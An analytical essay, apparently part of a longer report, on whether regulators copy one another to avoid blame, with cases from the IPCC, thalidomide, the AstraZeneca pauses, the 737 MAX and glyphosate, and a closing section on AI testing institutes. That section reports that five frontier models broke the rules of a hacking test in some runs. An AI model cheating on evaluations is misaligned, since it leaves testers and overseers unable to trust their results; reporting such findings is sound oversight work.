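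Rajan had less to lose from being wrong than most of his colleagues, since he was a well-known professor who returned to the University of Chicago at the end of 2006. The speech evidently did him no lasting harm. After the crisis, people repeatedly cited it as proof of his foresight, and in 2013 he became governor of India's central bank. But economists whose lone warnings proved wrong are harder to find, so his career is a poor guide to what a dissenter should expect.

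### Whether climate assessments err towards caution

The IMF's staff could be proved wrong within a few years, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses published research, makes projections for a century ahead. Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists more often understated climate change than exaggerated it, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". The IPCC's critics have often accused climate scientists of exaggerating.

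Brysse and colleagues relied mainly on earlier studies that compared projections with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC's best estimate implied that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, but satellites measured 3.3 millimetres. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than most models had projected. Temperatures were in the upper part of the projected range, and carbon dioxide followed the projections closely. They also found some overestimates, but fewer than underestimates.

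The IPCC's 2007 report shows how a cautious estimate can arise without anyone lying. It projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists had no agreed way to calculate it. The report said so, but readers who remembered only the range would have thought the worst case milder than many experts did. The next report, in 2013, included an estimate for the ice and raised the top of the range to 98 centimetres.

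Later comparisons make a general bias towards caution look doubtful. From 1998 to 2012, temperatures rose more slowly than in 111 of the 114 model runs that the IPCC examined. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 temperature projections published since 1970. Ten matched observed temperatures, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on climate.

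Even for sea level, the result depends on which report one checks. Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) found that the IPCC's middle projection from 1996 implied a rise of about 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and the sea rose by about 9. The projection underestimated ice-sheet melting, but other errors partly offset this. The IPCC seems to have been too cautious about processes that scientists understood poorly, especially ice sheets, and fairly accurate about the rest.

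Brysse and colleagues explain the caution mainly by the norms of science, such as restraint and scepticism. A scientist who has absorbed these norms will demand more evidence for a dramatic claim even if nobody is watching. She may also worry that making such a claim would hurt her reputation among colleagues. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so political pressure could also produce caution. Comparing projections with measurements cannot show how much each cause contributed.

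The IPCC case shows that official caution can lead to either false alarms or missed dangers. A cautious drug regulator keeps drugs it has doubts about off the market, whereas a cautious climate assessor leaves out dangers it is unsure of. The IPCC cannot block anything, the harm it warns of is decades away, and its critics look for exaggeration, so it has the same reason to fear false alarms as an advisory AI institute.

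### The official who held up thalidomide

In September 1960 an American company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in many countries. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined a month earlier, because it looked like an easy case. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

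Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was too weak. She told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, and she did this again each time it sent more material. The company complained to her superiors. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal linking the drug to nerve damage, and she later asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

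Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had fewer than 20 known cases, and the company had given the drug to doctors there for trials. After *The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, President Kennedy gave her a medal. In October, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked and ended the rule that let a drug onto the market if the FDA did not object.

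In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter draws on the FDA's files and other archives to argue that the agency's image as the public's protector became a source of power in its own right. For decades it helped the FDA win arguments with companies, courts and politicians, and foreign regulators imitated the agency's methods. Carpenter also disputes the popular story of Frances Kelsey as a lone heroine who blocked thalidomide, because the FDA's reviewers had been demanding better evidence for years before she arrived.

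The thalidomide case contradicts Keynes's stronger claim about being right alone. It also suggests that the two-manager model sets the reward for a correct lone warning far too low. In the worked example, Institute B's reputation after such a warning was only 0.53. With everything else unchanged, it would have to reach 0.98 for dissent to be as attractive as copying. That would mean near-certainty that the institute is able. Few events could produce such certainty, but thalidomide may have come close for the FDA.

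Kelsey had no guarantee that events would vindicate her. If thalidomide had been harmless, she would have delayed a useful sleeping pill for a year and a half over missing paperwork, and historians would not have written about her. An official who wanted to avoid deciding would also have sent repeated requests for more data. Kelsey's questions about the drug's effects on the body are good evidence that she doubted its safety, but her delays would look the same as defensive ones in a bare list of dates.

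### Why a harmful drug is easier to see than a delayed one

In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while the hearings that criticised it for approving one were too numerous to count. Part of the reason is that the victims of delay are very hard to identify.

Suppose 100,000 people have a heart disease that kills 5 per cent of them each year, and a new drug would lower this to 4 per cent. Delaying the drug by a year causes 1,000 more deaths. But no doctor can tell which 1,000 of the 5,000 patients who die that year the drug would have saved, so their families have no reason to blame the regulator.

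Thalidomide's victims were much easier to recognise, because the limb defects it caused were extremely rare. A few cases in one clinic were enough to make a doctor suspicious. Even so, the drug had been on sale in West Germany for four years before anyone established the link.

Harm from an approved drug can stay hidden too, if it looks like an ordinary illness. Vioxx, the painkiller that worried Dr Katona's committee, increased the risk of heart attacks, which are common among the older people who took it. It stayed on the market for five years, until a large trial compared it with a placebo. Officials who fear blame are therefore likely to worry most about harms that people can easily trace. An AI regulator who feared blame would worry more about a system that might break into a power company's network than about one that gave slightly bad medical advice to millions of people.

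Patients can draw attention to delays in drug approval if they organise. In October 1988, more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters and accused it of letting people die while it waited for evidence. By the end of 1992, the agency had introduced a faster route for drugs against serious diseases. Carpenter found in a 2002 statistical study that the FDA generally approved drugs sooner for diseases with more press coverage or wealthier patient groups. These results are consistent with the agency responding to whoever can blame it, though the same groups may also have persuaded it that their diseases deserved priority.

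### Whose reputation is at stake

The two-manager model represents an institute as one person with a career. An agency cannot look for another job, but the thalidomide case shows that it can gain or lose powers, money and trust, so in that sense it has career concerns. These concerns will affect its verdicts only if the people who write the verdicts care what happens to the agency.

Regulators who issue a lone warning may leave office before they can benefit from being right. Suppose an institute's director serves for four years and issues such a warning on her first day. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that events will show who was right, the chance that this happens during her term is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. She will face the irritation of ministers and developers at once, but two times out of three her successor will receive the credit or the blame.

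An official may also care about the opinions of people within the same organisation. At the IMF, an economist's promotion depended on supervisors who held the prevailing view. The IMF would have gained a great deal from predicting the crisis, yet its staff believed that predicting it could end their careers. The economist Canice Prendergast described this problem in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). If a manager can judge a subordinate's work only by comparing it with his own opinion, the subordinate does best to report what she thinks the manager believes.

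This kind of conformity differs from reputational herding between agencies. An economist who repeats her supervisor's opinion might contradict every other institution, if her supervisor does. Two agencies could also reach the same verdict because their managers happen to agree, while junior staff in both keep their doubts to themselves.

Staff and their organisation may compete to avoid the same blame. Farrow found that detailed rules protected the police force more than its officers. The force could say it had given proper guidance to an officer who broke the rules, but an officer who followed them might still face a long investigation if someone died. Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, describe officials who do nothing, or choose something less useful to the public, for fear of personal losses. An agency that wanted to issue a bold warning could therefore find nobody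 willing to sign it.

An agency may have more to gain from dissent than its staff do. In an earlier book, *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter argued that agencies win independence partly by persuading people that they offer something no other body can. An institute that only repeated another's verdicts would give the legislature little reason to fund it. A minister might still prefer it to do so, because if an AI system later caused a disaster, he could point out that other countries had passed it too.

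Signed reports can show which of these interests prevailed. When the FDA approves a new drug, it publishes its reviewers' assessments, including those of reviewers who disagreed. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, and published a review by one of its statisticians, who had concluded that there was not enough evidence that the drug worked. If an AI institute published its testers' signed reports alongside its verdict, outsiders could see whether the testers themselves had agreed with the earlier verdict or someone above them had.

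## Cases in which regulators acted one after another

National regulators often judge the same product within days of one another. Because their decisions are dated, an outsider can work out what evidence each regulator had and whose decision it could have copied. The dates can make some explanations of agreement much less likely than others, though they do not reveal motives.

### The AstraZeneca vaccine

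By 10 March 2021, about 5 million people in the European Economic Area had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, had 30 reports of blood clots among them. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* reports that the EMA said clots were no more common in vaccinated people than in the general population. The World Health Organization (WHO) advised countries to keep vaccinating. But many national authorities, which can suspend a medicine on their own, suspended the vaccine.

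| March 2021 | Decision | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Austria stops using one batch | A death and a serious illness among people who had received that batch |
| 11 | Denmark suspends the vaccine, and Norway and Iceland do so the same day | A death in Denmark from an unclear cause |
| 14 | Ireland and the Netherlands suspend it | Norwegian reports of unusual clots in younger people |
| 15 | Germany suspends it, and France, Italy and Spain follow within hours | Seven German cases of a rare clot in the brain |
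| 18 | The EMA finds that the benefits outweigh the risks | A review of the reported cases |
| 19 | Germany, France and Italy resume vaccination | The EMA's finding |

Germany had strong evidence of its own. Its vaccine regulator, the Paul Ehrlich Institute, had seven reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when it would have expected about one. Seven or more would occur by chance only about once in 12,000 times. The pattern didn't show in the EMA's total of 30 because that total combined all kinds of clots, and ordinary clots are common.

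Italy's decision looks much more like reputational herding. On 15 March the Italian Medicines Agency announced a temporary ban on the AstraZeneca vaccine "in line with similar measures adopted by other European countries" (AIFA's *Precautionary suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021)). The next day its director, Nicola Magrini, told the newspaper la Repubblica that Italy had suspended the vaccine because several countries, including Germany and France, had chosen to interrupt vaccination. "The choice is a political one," he said, as Reuters reported. He also said that the vaccine was safe and its balance of benefit and risk "widely positive".

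Informational herding does not explain this well. A regulator who copies a verdict because it is good evidence should come to share the concern behind it, but Magrini gave other countries' decisions as his reason and still called the vaccine safe. The remaining explanations are shared blame and political pressure. Prentis's *Italian regulator says AstraZeneca vaccine suspensions are 'political'* reports that Italy acted after discussions with its own health authorities and with other countries, and "political" would be a natural word for a choice that ministers had made. Guido Rasi, who had led both the EMA and the Italian agency, also called the suspension political and said that a "domino effect" had started in Germany (Fedaiisf's *AstraZeneca vacino suspension* (2021)).

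Both explanations may be right. If ministers feared being the last to use a vaccine that then killed someone, they were avoiding blame, and the agency felt their fear as political pressure. Magrini may also have seen no harm in a short pause, since a regulator can believe that a vaccine does more good than harm and still want a few days to check.

However, the pause hurt public confidence in the vaccine. A YouGov poll taken between 12 and 18 March found that people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to consider it unsafe than safe, which earlier polls had not found. Most of the dozen countries that suspended the vaccine had few suspicious cases of their own, so counting each suspension as a separate finding of danger would have been badly misleading.

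The number of countries that joined in is also easy to overstate. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* lists 17 EU members that had suspended the vaccine by 16 March, which leaves ten that had not, including Belgium. *DIC-Like Syndrome Following Administration of ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination* has a different list, which includes Poland and Greece but omits Germany. The lists probably differ partly because some countries, such as Austria, stopped only one batch.

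Britain did not suspend the vaccine either. By the end of March it had given more than 20 million first doses, so it had more data than any other European country but also more to lose by admitting a problem. On 18 March the British regulator said the evidence did not suggest the vaccine caused clots, while the EMA considered a link possible, according to *COVID-19, Vaccines, and Thrombotic Events*. On 7 April a WHO committee called the link plausible but not confirmed, and Britain advised offering people under 30 a different vaccine. *'Erring on the side of rare events'* reports that British officials eventually identified 168 cases of the rare clots and 32 deaths. That is roughly eight cases per million first doses.

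The countries that copied Germany had therefore repeated a warning about a real danger, though the vaccine was still much safer than the disease for most older people. Regulators can reach a correct verdict by copying, so the outcome is weak evidence of why Italy joined in.

The regulators soon diverged. On 18 March Italy announced that it would lift its ban as soon as the EMA's committee released its opinion, and most countries resumed vaccinations within about a week. Denmark never did, and Sweden, Finland and Iceland moved towards limiting the vaccine to certain groups. The EMA had collected cases from many countries, so it was reasonable to follow its opinion, which drew on evidence that no single country had. That the Nordic countries did not resume with the others suggests that they were using their own judgment by then, whatever had first led them to suspend the vaccine.

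### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another 737 MAX had crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta less than five months earlier, killing 189. China grounded the model on 11 March, pointing out that both planes were new and had crashed soon after take-off. Britain, the EU, Australia and others followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane two years earlier, waited until 13 March. By then more than 40 countries had banned it, according to BloombergQuint's *Senators Zero In on Boeing Safety Feature Linked to Twin Crashes*.

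Two weeks later the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, defended the delay before a Senate subcommittee. According to his written statement, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The State of Airline Safety* (2023), the agency sent other countries a list on 11 March of what it had done about the plane since the first crash. He said it then reviewed pilots' reports and safety data from American airlines and found no basis for a grounding, and that other countries' regulators had sent it no data that would justify one.

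Elwell wrote that on 13 March investigators reported new evidence from the wreckage about the plane's configuration just after take-off. Combined with improved satellite data on its flight path, this pointed to similarities with the first crash. The FAA grounded the 737 Max the same day. Elwell conceded that the United States might have been the last country to act, but said that it and Canada were the first to act "with data" (Roll Call's *FAA administrator defends decisions on Boeing 737 Max* (2019)).

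The timing supports him. The FAA held out for two days as it became more isolated, then changed its mind within hours of receiving the satellite data. Canada, which had also held out, grounded the plane that morning and cited the same kind of data.

But the new data did not show what had caused the crash. Elwell said it indicated "some similarities" that called for more investigation of a possible shared cause. The two crashes already had obvious similarities on 10 March. If the 737 MAX had made half a million flights by then, and a modern airliner normally has one fatal crash in every three million flights, the chance of two or more crashes would be only about 1.2 per cent. Regulators therefore had reason to worry before the satellite data arrived.

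The FAA also had unpublished evidence of its own. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix to the plane's flight-control software, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA responded by warning pilots while Boeing worked on the fix. A House committee released the staff's analysis in December 2019, a year after they wrote it. Elaine Chao, the transportation secretary, told another Senate hearing that the agency had no factual basis for a grounding before 13 March, but the analysis makes that harder to accept.

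The satellite data probably determined which day the FAA acted, and the FAA probably required less data because it was isolated. President Trump announced the grounding himself, which suggests the White House was involved too. Elwell's testimony cannot settle the matter, because he was defending himself to senators who wanted to know why he had been so slow.

Concern for reputation could just as easily explain the delay. The FAA had approved the plane, and grounding it would invite questions about that approval. In Prendergast and Stole's model, an established expert stands by an old judgment for this reason. Senator Roger Wicker noted at the hearing that the FAA had long been considered the international "gold standard", so the agency had a strong reputation to protect. But an honest regulator that required more evidence before interrupting air travel would also have waited.

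The countries that acted earlier all knew about both crashes, and this shared evidence is enough to explain why they acted within two days of each other, even if none of them copied China. Still, Elwell said that officials in other countries had called the FAA after issuing their bans to ask what data it had, because they would need that data to lift the bans. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Congress Questions Officials on Boeing 737 MAX and FAA Regulations* explains that a regulator with a definite reason for grounding a plane knows what has to change before the plane can fly again. An AI institute that repeated another's warning without evidence of its own would likewise struggle to decide when to withdraw it.

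Other regulators had relied far more on American judgment when they first approved the plane. Under agreements meant to avoid duplicate testing, they accepted much of the FAA's certification work. This was partly a legal arrangement and partly a sensible use of a respected agency's findings, but it meant that several approvals rested largely on one examination. After the crashes, Europe's regulator carried out its own review and test flights. The FAA allowed the plane to fly again in November 2020, Europe in January 2021 and China in December 2021. These much wider gaps suggest that the regulators relied on one another less than before.

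### COVID-19 restrictions in the spring of 2020

The vaccine and aircraft cases each provide only one sequence of decisions. The first months of the pandemic provide many more, because dozens of governments had to decide whether to close schools and workplaces, ban public events and restrict travel. These were political decisions rather than regulators' verdicts, but they allow a statistical test of whether neighbours influenced governments more than local conditions did.

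*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, between 15 January and 30 March 2020. About 80 per cent of these countries adopted the same four restrictions within two weeks in March, although their hospitals, populations and numbers of infections differed greatly.

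The researchers used a Cox model, which estimates how conditions raise or lower the chance that a country will adopt a policy on a given day if it hasn't already. They applied it to data covering 138 adoptions of nationwide restrictions and public information campaigns. For each policy and day, they counted how many countries in the same region, such as northern or southern Europe, had already adopted it. They also included deaths per head, hospital beds, population density, income and a measure of democracy.

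Each earlier adoption in the region raised a country's daily chance of adopting by 32 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 54 per cent. Three earlier adoptions would therefore multiply that chance by about 2.3. A country's own deaths were a poor predictor. Countries with more deaths appeared to act more slowly, but the estimate was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Using confirmed cases instead of deaths did not change the main results.

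Sebhatu and colleagues conclude that governments followed one another instead of responding to their own situations. They suggest that acting together may protect leaders from looking like laggards, and they quote the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who wrote that measures in one country create pressure elsewhere "under fear of being accused of negligence". This would be blame avoidance, but their data don't measure what leaders feared. They leave it to future research to separate learning from imitation and coercion.

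Ignoring local deaths may have been reasonable. If infections double every three days and people die three weeks after infection, infections will have grown 128-fold by the time the first victims die, so a government that waited for deaths at home would act far too late. Deaths in a neighbouring country whose epidemic was two weeks ahead would be a much better guide, and a government that used them would be learning from evidence rather than protecting its reputation.

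The model may also overestimate the influence of neighbours. It measures time from each country's first reported case, but the number of neighbours with restrictions rose with the calendar date, as did other causes of alarm that March, such as reports from overwhelmed Italian hospitals and Imperial College's widely read forecast of 16 March. Part of the 32 per cent could therefore be the effect of news that reached every government at once. Sebhatu and colleagues found that the WHO's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March did not explain their results, but that check covers only one event in several weeks of bad news.

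The effect was weaker when earlier adoptions were counted across the whole OECD instead of the region. Worldwide news alone would not produce that difference. But neighbouring countries tend to have outbreaks at about the same time, so the difference could still reflect common evidence. *The value conflict between freedom and security* adds that many national pandemic plans already included school closures. Countries that carried out similar plans at similar times would look like imitators in a model of this kind.

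The result for democracies fits blame avoidance better. More democratic countries were slower to impose restrictions but responded more strongly to their neighbours. The estimates imply that when one more country in the region had already adopted restrictions, the daily chance of adoption rose by roughly 50 per cent in a country somewhat more democratic than average, and by roughly 20 per cent in one somewhat less so. Leaders who face a free press and competitive elections have more reason to fear an unfavourable comparison with neighbouring countries. They may also get better information about what those countries are doing, so even this result does not show that they acted to avoid blame.

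### Glyphosate and the cost of standing alone

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), a WHO body, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Its panel of 17 scientists found limited evidence of cancer in people and sufficient evidence in laboratory animals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), however, had found evidence against a cancer risk in 1991, and German officials had recently reached a similar view in a draft assessment for the EU.

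Other bodies then contradicted IARC. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in November 2015 that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. In May 2016 a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency found it unlikely to cause cancer through the diet. The European Chemicals Agency declined to classify it as a carcinogen in March 2017, and the EPA called it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" that December.

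IARC's defenders often reply that the bodies were answering different questions. IARC judges hazard, or whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure. A pesticide regulator usually has to judge risk, or how likely the substance is to cause cancer at the levels people encounter. A chemical might cause cancer in workers who spray it every week and still be harmless in the traces found in bread. The joint panel's finding on diet is therefore compatible with IARC's.

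This reply resolves only part of the conflict, because the two European agencies also judged hazard. They disagreed with IARC partly because they used different evidence. IARC considers only publicly available studies, and it looked at commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate. The European agencies concentrated on glyphosate itself and also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted.

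The choice of studies mattered a great deal when IARC and the EPA judged whether glyphosate damages genes. In 2019 the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared the studies each had used. The EPA had relied mostly on studies commissioned by manufacturers, 99 per cent of which found no damage, while IARC had relied mostly on published studies, 70 per cent of which found some. Benbrook had been an expert witness for people suing a glyphosate manufacturer, but two panels using such different studies could honestly disagree.

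Shared evidence also best explains why the other agencies agreed. They had many of the same company studies, and the European Food Safety Authority built on the German assessment. A 2019 report commissioned by members of the European Parliament found that about half of the German chapters on published health studies repeated text from the manufacturers' application. The German institute replied that it was normal practice to use an applicant's text after checking it. Either way, an outsider who treated the German and European verdicts as independent would have counted some of the same material twice.

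IARC faced opposition for dissenting. A planning document from Monsanto, glyphosate's main manufacturer, shows that the company intended to "orchestrate outcry" before IARC published its verdict. Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives questioned IARC's American funding, and one committee held a hearing on its work in 2018. Lawyers demanded documents from scientists who had served on the panel.

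Some of the criticism came from people with no stake in the product. In 2017 the journalist Kate Kelland reported that the panel's chairman had known of unpublished data from a large American study of farm workers that showed no link with cancer. IARC's rules excluded unpublished data. The study, published later that year, covered more than 54,000 people who applied pesticides and found no overall association between glyphosate and the type of cancer that had most concerned the panel.

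IARC also gained influence from its verdict. California added glyphosate to its list of carcinogens because of the verdict, and thousands of Americans with cancer used it in lawsuits. In 2020 Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, announced settlements of about $10 billion. IARC became far better known than if it had agreed with everyone else. This does not fit Keynes's view that unconventional judgment only damages a reputation. However, IARC has not been proved right, since scientists still disagree about glyphosate.

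There is little reason to think that IARC dissented to get attention. By 2015 it had assessed almost a thousand substances and other possible causes of cancer, and had put only one in its category for those that are probably not carcinogenic. A body with that record was unlikely to clear glyphosate. The panel members were also outside scientists with careers elsewhere, so they had less to fear from IARC's critics than its permanent staff did. Lukyanov and Vlasova's point about blocking also applies here. IARC cannot ban anything, so people went on using glyphosate, and further studies could test IARC's warning.

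### How often drug regulators agree

These cases became well known because regulators moved together or because one of them stood alone, as the FDA did over thalidomide. Few people write about the many occasions when two regulators quietly reach different conclusions. Famous cases can show how copying might happen, but to learn how common it is, researchers need to compare every decision of a certain kind, whether or not the regulators agreed.

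The EMA and the FDA compared their decisions on 107 applications to sell new drugs between 2014 and 2016. The EMA reported that they agreed on more than 90 per cent. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, reports that at the first decision, the EMA approved eight drugs that the FDA declined, and the FDA approved one that the EMA declined. After companies resubmitted applications or asked for re-examination, only two disagreements remained, both over drugs that the EMA alone had approved.

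Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because both agencies approve most applications. If each rejected 5 per cent of applications at random, they would still agree 90.5 per cent of the time. A high rate of agreement on approvals therefore does not show that the agencies copy each other or that their tests are good.

Much of the agreement probably comes from shared evidence, because companies usually send the EMA and FDA the same trials. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* found that 17 of 21 matched decisions used the same main trials. The agencies also raised remarkably similar questions about the same applications, according to Brennan. An EMA official attributed the agreement to closer cooperation since 2003, but said the agencies evaluate applications independently.

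The way the early disagreements ended also suggests that the FDA was responding to evidence. When the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, it had usually received extra data, which the EMA had already seen when it first approved the drug. The FDA may also have noticed the European approval, but the extra data gave it good reason to change its mind anyway.

Later European decisions show that an agency will sometimes contradict a respected agency that decided first. In 2019 an EMA committee rejected a sickle cell drug that the FDA had already approved. The FDA had concluded from the main trial that patients taking the drug went to hospital less often, but the committee concluded that the same trial did not show that the drug worked. In 2018 the committee had also rejected two other drugs that the FDA had approved the year before.

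When one agency regularly goes first, the later ones have more opportunity to copy it. Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026), in *FDA first to global follow-on*, traced 36 cancer drugs that the FDA was the first to approve between 2019 and 2023, using a faster procedure that accepts early evidence. By January 2025 the EMA had approved 28 of them, Australia 20 and Japan 15. A missing approval does not necessarily mean a refusal, because the company may never have applied.

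Australia's regulator followed the FDA's analysis most closely, and companies typically applied there more than 600 days after applying in the United States. The EMA, which usually received applications within a month of the FDA receiving them, more often used later data or approved a drug for a wider group of patients. We would expect this pattern if a smaller agency deferred to a larger one whose reasoning it had time to read. But companies may have sent Australia the same analysis that had succeeded in the United States. Even if Australian officials deferred to the FDA, relying on an agency with more staff is a sensible way to use scarce resources.

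The rate of agreement also depends on which drugs a researcher counts. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, found that between 2013 and 2023 both agencies approved 347 new drugs, while only the FDA approved another 185 and only the EMA approved another 42. By that count they agreed on about 60 per cent. This count treats a drug that a company never submitted to one agency like a drug that the agency refused, so the lower figure does not mean that the agencies often reached opposite decisions.

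### Warnings without a herd

Drug safety warnings are a better comparison with the vaccine and aircraft cases. If regulators copy warnings more readily than clearances, one country's warning about a drug should often lead to warnings in other countries.

Drug regulators often differ on whether to warn about the same risk. Researchers compared warnings about 680 drug risks in Britain, Canada, the United States and Australia between 2007 and 2016. *MHRA More Likely Than Other Regulators to Issue a Safety Advisory* (Brennan, 2019) reports that Britain warned about 52 per cent of the risks that concerned drugs on its market, Canada 50 per cent, the United States 41 per cent and Australia 30 per cent. According to the UBC Faculty of Medicine, all four were consistent in their decision to warn only 10 per cent of the time.

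Some agreement would occur by chance. If the four regulators had issued warnings at these rates but decided independently, all four would have warned about 3 or 4 per cent of the risks that at least one of them warned about, or about 24 of the 680. Someone looking for herding could therefore find two dozen unanimous warnings even if no regulator had copied another or looked at the same evidence. The actual rate is higher, but common evidence could easily account for the difference.

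The figures may understate how much the regulators agreed about the dangers. An FDA official said that regulators mainly communicate new risks by changing a drug's label, and that each has its own criteria for issuing a separate warning. He added that they share information to understand each other's reasons, not to reach the same decision.

Regulators in the same system can make different safety decisions. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* examined 95 safety notices and withdrawals in France, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain, which was then an EU member. Only 20 appeared in all four countries, and 16 appeared in just one. These regulators shared the EMA's assessments and had frequent contact, so a strong tendency to copy warnings should have produced more uniform results.

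Withdrawals of dangerous drugs have also varied between countries. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* looked at drugs that doctors had linked to deaths, and found only 26 that regulators or companies had reportedly withdrawn in every country where the drugs were sold. Norway and Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a different label.

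This makes it unlikely that regulators routinely copy each other's warnings, though they may still do so when the public is watching closely. Germany's suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine was widely known in Europe, but few patients in Australia would have heard of a Canadian notice about an ordinary drug. An official who feared blame would have had much more reason to follow in the first case than in the second. However, the best-known warnings may also concern the most serious dangers, which regulators could recognise without copying anyone.

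As with the drug committees' votes, differences in publicity could help distinguish these explanations. If officials were copying to avoid blame, warnings that got heavy press coverage in the other three countries should have spread further than warnings that got little coverage but involved equally serious risks and equally strong evidence. The same comparison would work for actions against AI products once there are enough of them.

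## What the record of AI oversight bodies shows so far

Britain set up the first state institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, so AI oversight bodies have a record of about three years. Much of that record is secret. Outsiders can use the public part to learn a good deal about who can harm these bodies, but much less about whether they copy one another.

### Who can reward or punish the testers

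Britain's AI Security Institute needs the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests. It has no legal power to make them share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding powers. The government answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

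A developer could therefore punish an unwelcome report by withholding its next model, and the US government can pressure the institute through the developers. After the White House asked developers in September 2026 to let US agencies test first, the institute took 17 days to regain early access. A few months earlier, according to a peer quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to block everyone except US citizens from using two models. Neither step seems to have been a response to the institute's conclusions, so they do not show that harsh reports led it to lose access, but its staff now know that it can lose access quickly.

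Members of Parliament have less influence. In a letter to the institute's director, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Legislators who struggle to get a meeting do not yet fit the two-manager model, which assumes an attentive audience.

The American body, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. In April 2026 it lost its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote that many people attributed his departure to the administration's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, although an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary.

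A director who stays for three months can hardly build a reputation for accuracy. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that it will become clear who was right, the chance within three months is 2.6 per cent, compared with 34 per cent over a four-year term. Such a director has much more to fear from political pressure by the White House than from being wrong.

CAISI also has supporters, including OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, which has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. A body short of money has a reason not to offend its allies, but this support need not make the centre lenient, since a company may want a competent official tester for its own protection.

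The European Commission depends less on developers' cooperation because it can demand information and impose fines. But companies can challenge those fines at the EU's Court of Justice, so the Commission has to consider which decisions it can defend there. A published test by a respected national institute would strengthen its case, so the Commission might wait for one before acting, even if it had good evidence of its own.

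The people who test AI models also have a reputation to maintain with the companies that may one day employ them. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it pays less than the private sector, so some of them will presumably return to industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic soon after she left in early 2025.

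It is unclear how this job market affects testers. AI companies might encourage them to stand out by hiring those who find faults that others miss, or to keep quiet by avoiding those who have embarrassed a company in public. Neither would give testers much reason to copy another institute, unless employers also think less of testers whose results don't match everyone else's.

### Findings without verdicts

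Real institutes seldom announce that a system is safe or dangerous, as each institute in the worked example did. In April 2026 a British minister described the AI Security Institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* accordingly describes what models can do. For example, models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023.

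The institute does publish unflattering results about named models. In 475 runs each, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules of a hacking test between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of the time, according to institute figures reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Readers have to decide for themselves whether these rates are acceptable.

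It is harder to match another institute's number like this than to match its verdict. A director whose team measured 14 per cent cannot publish another institute's 8 per cent without falsifying the result. But she can add caveats to the figure, leave it out, or delay the report until another institute has published. If reputational herding occurs among AI institutes, it will probably take one of these forms.

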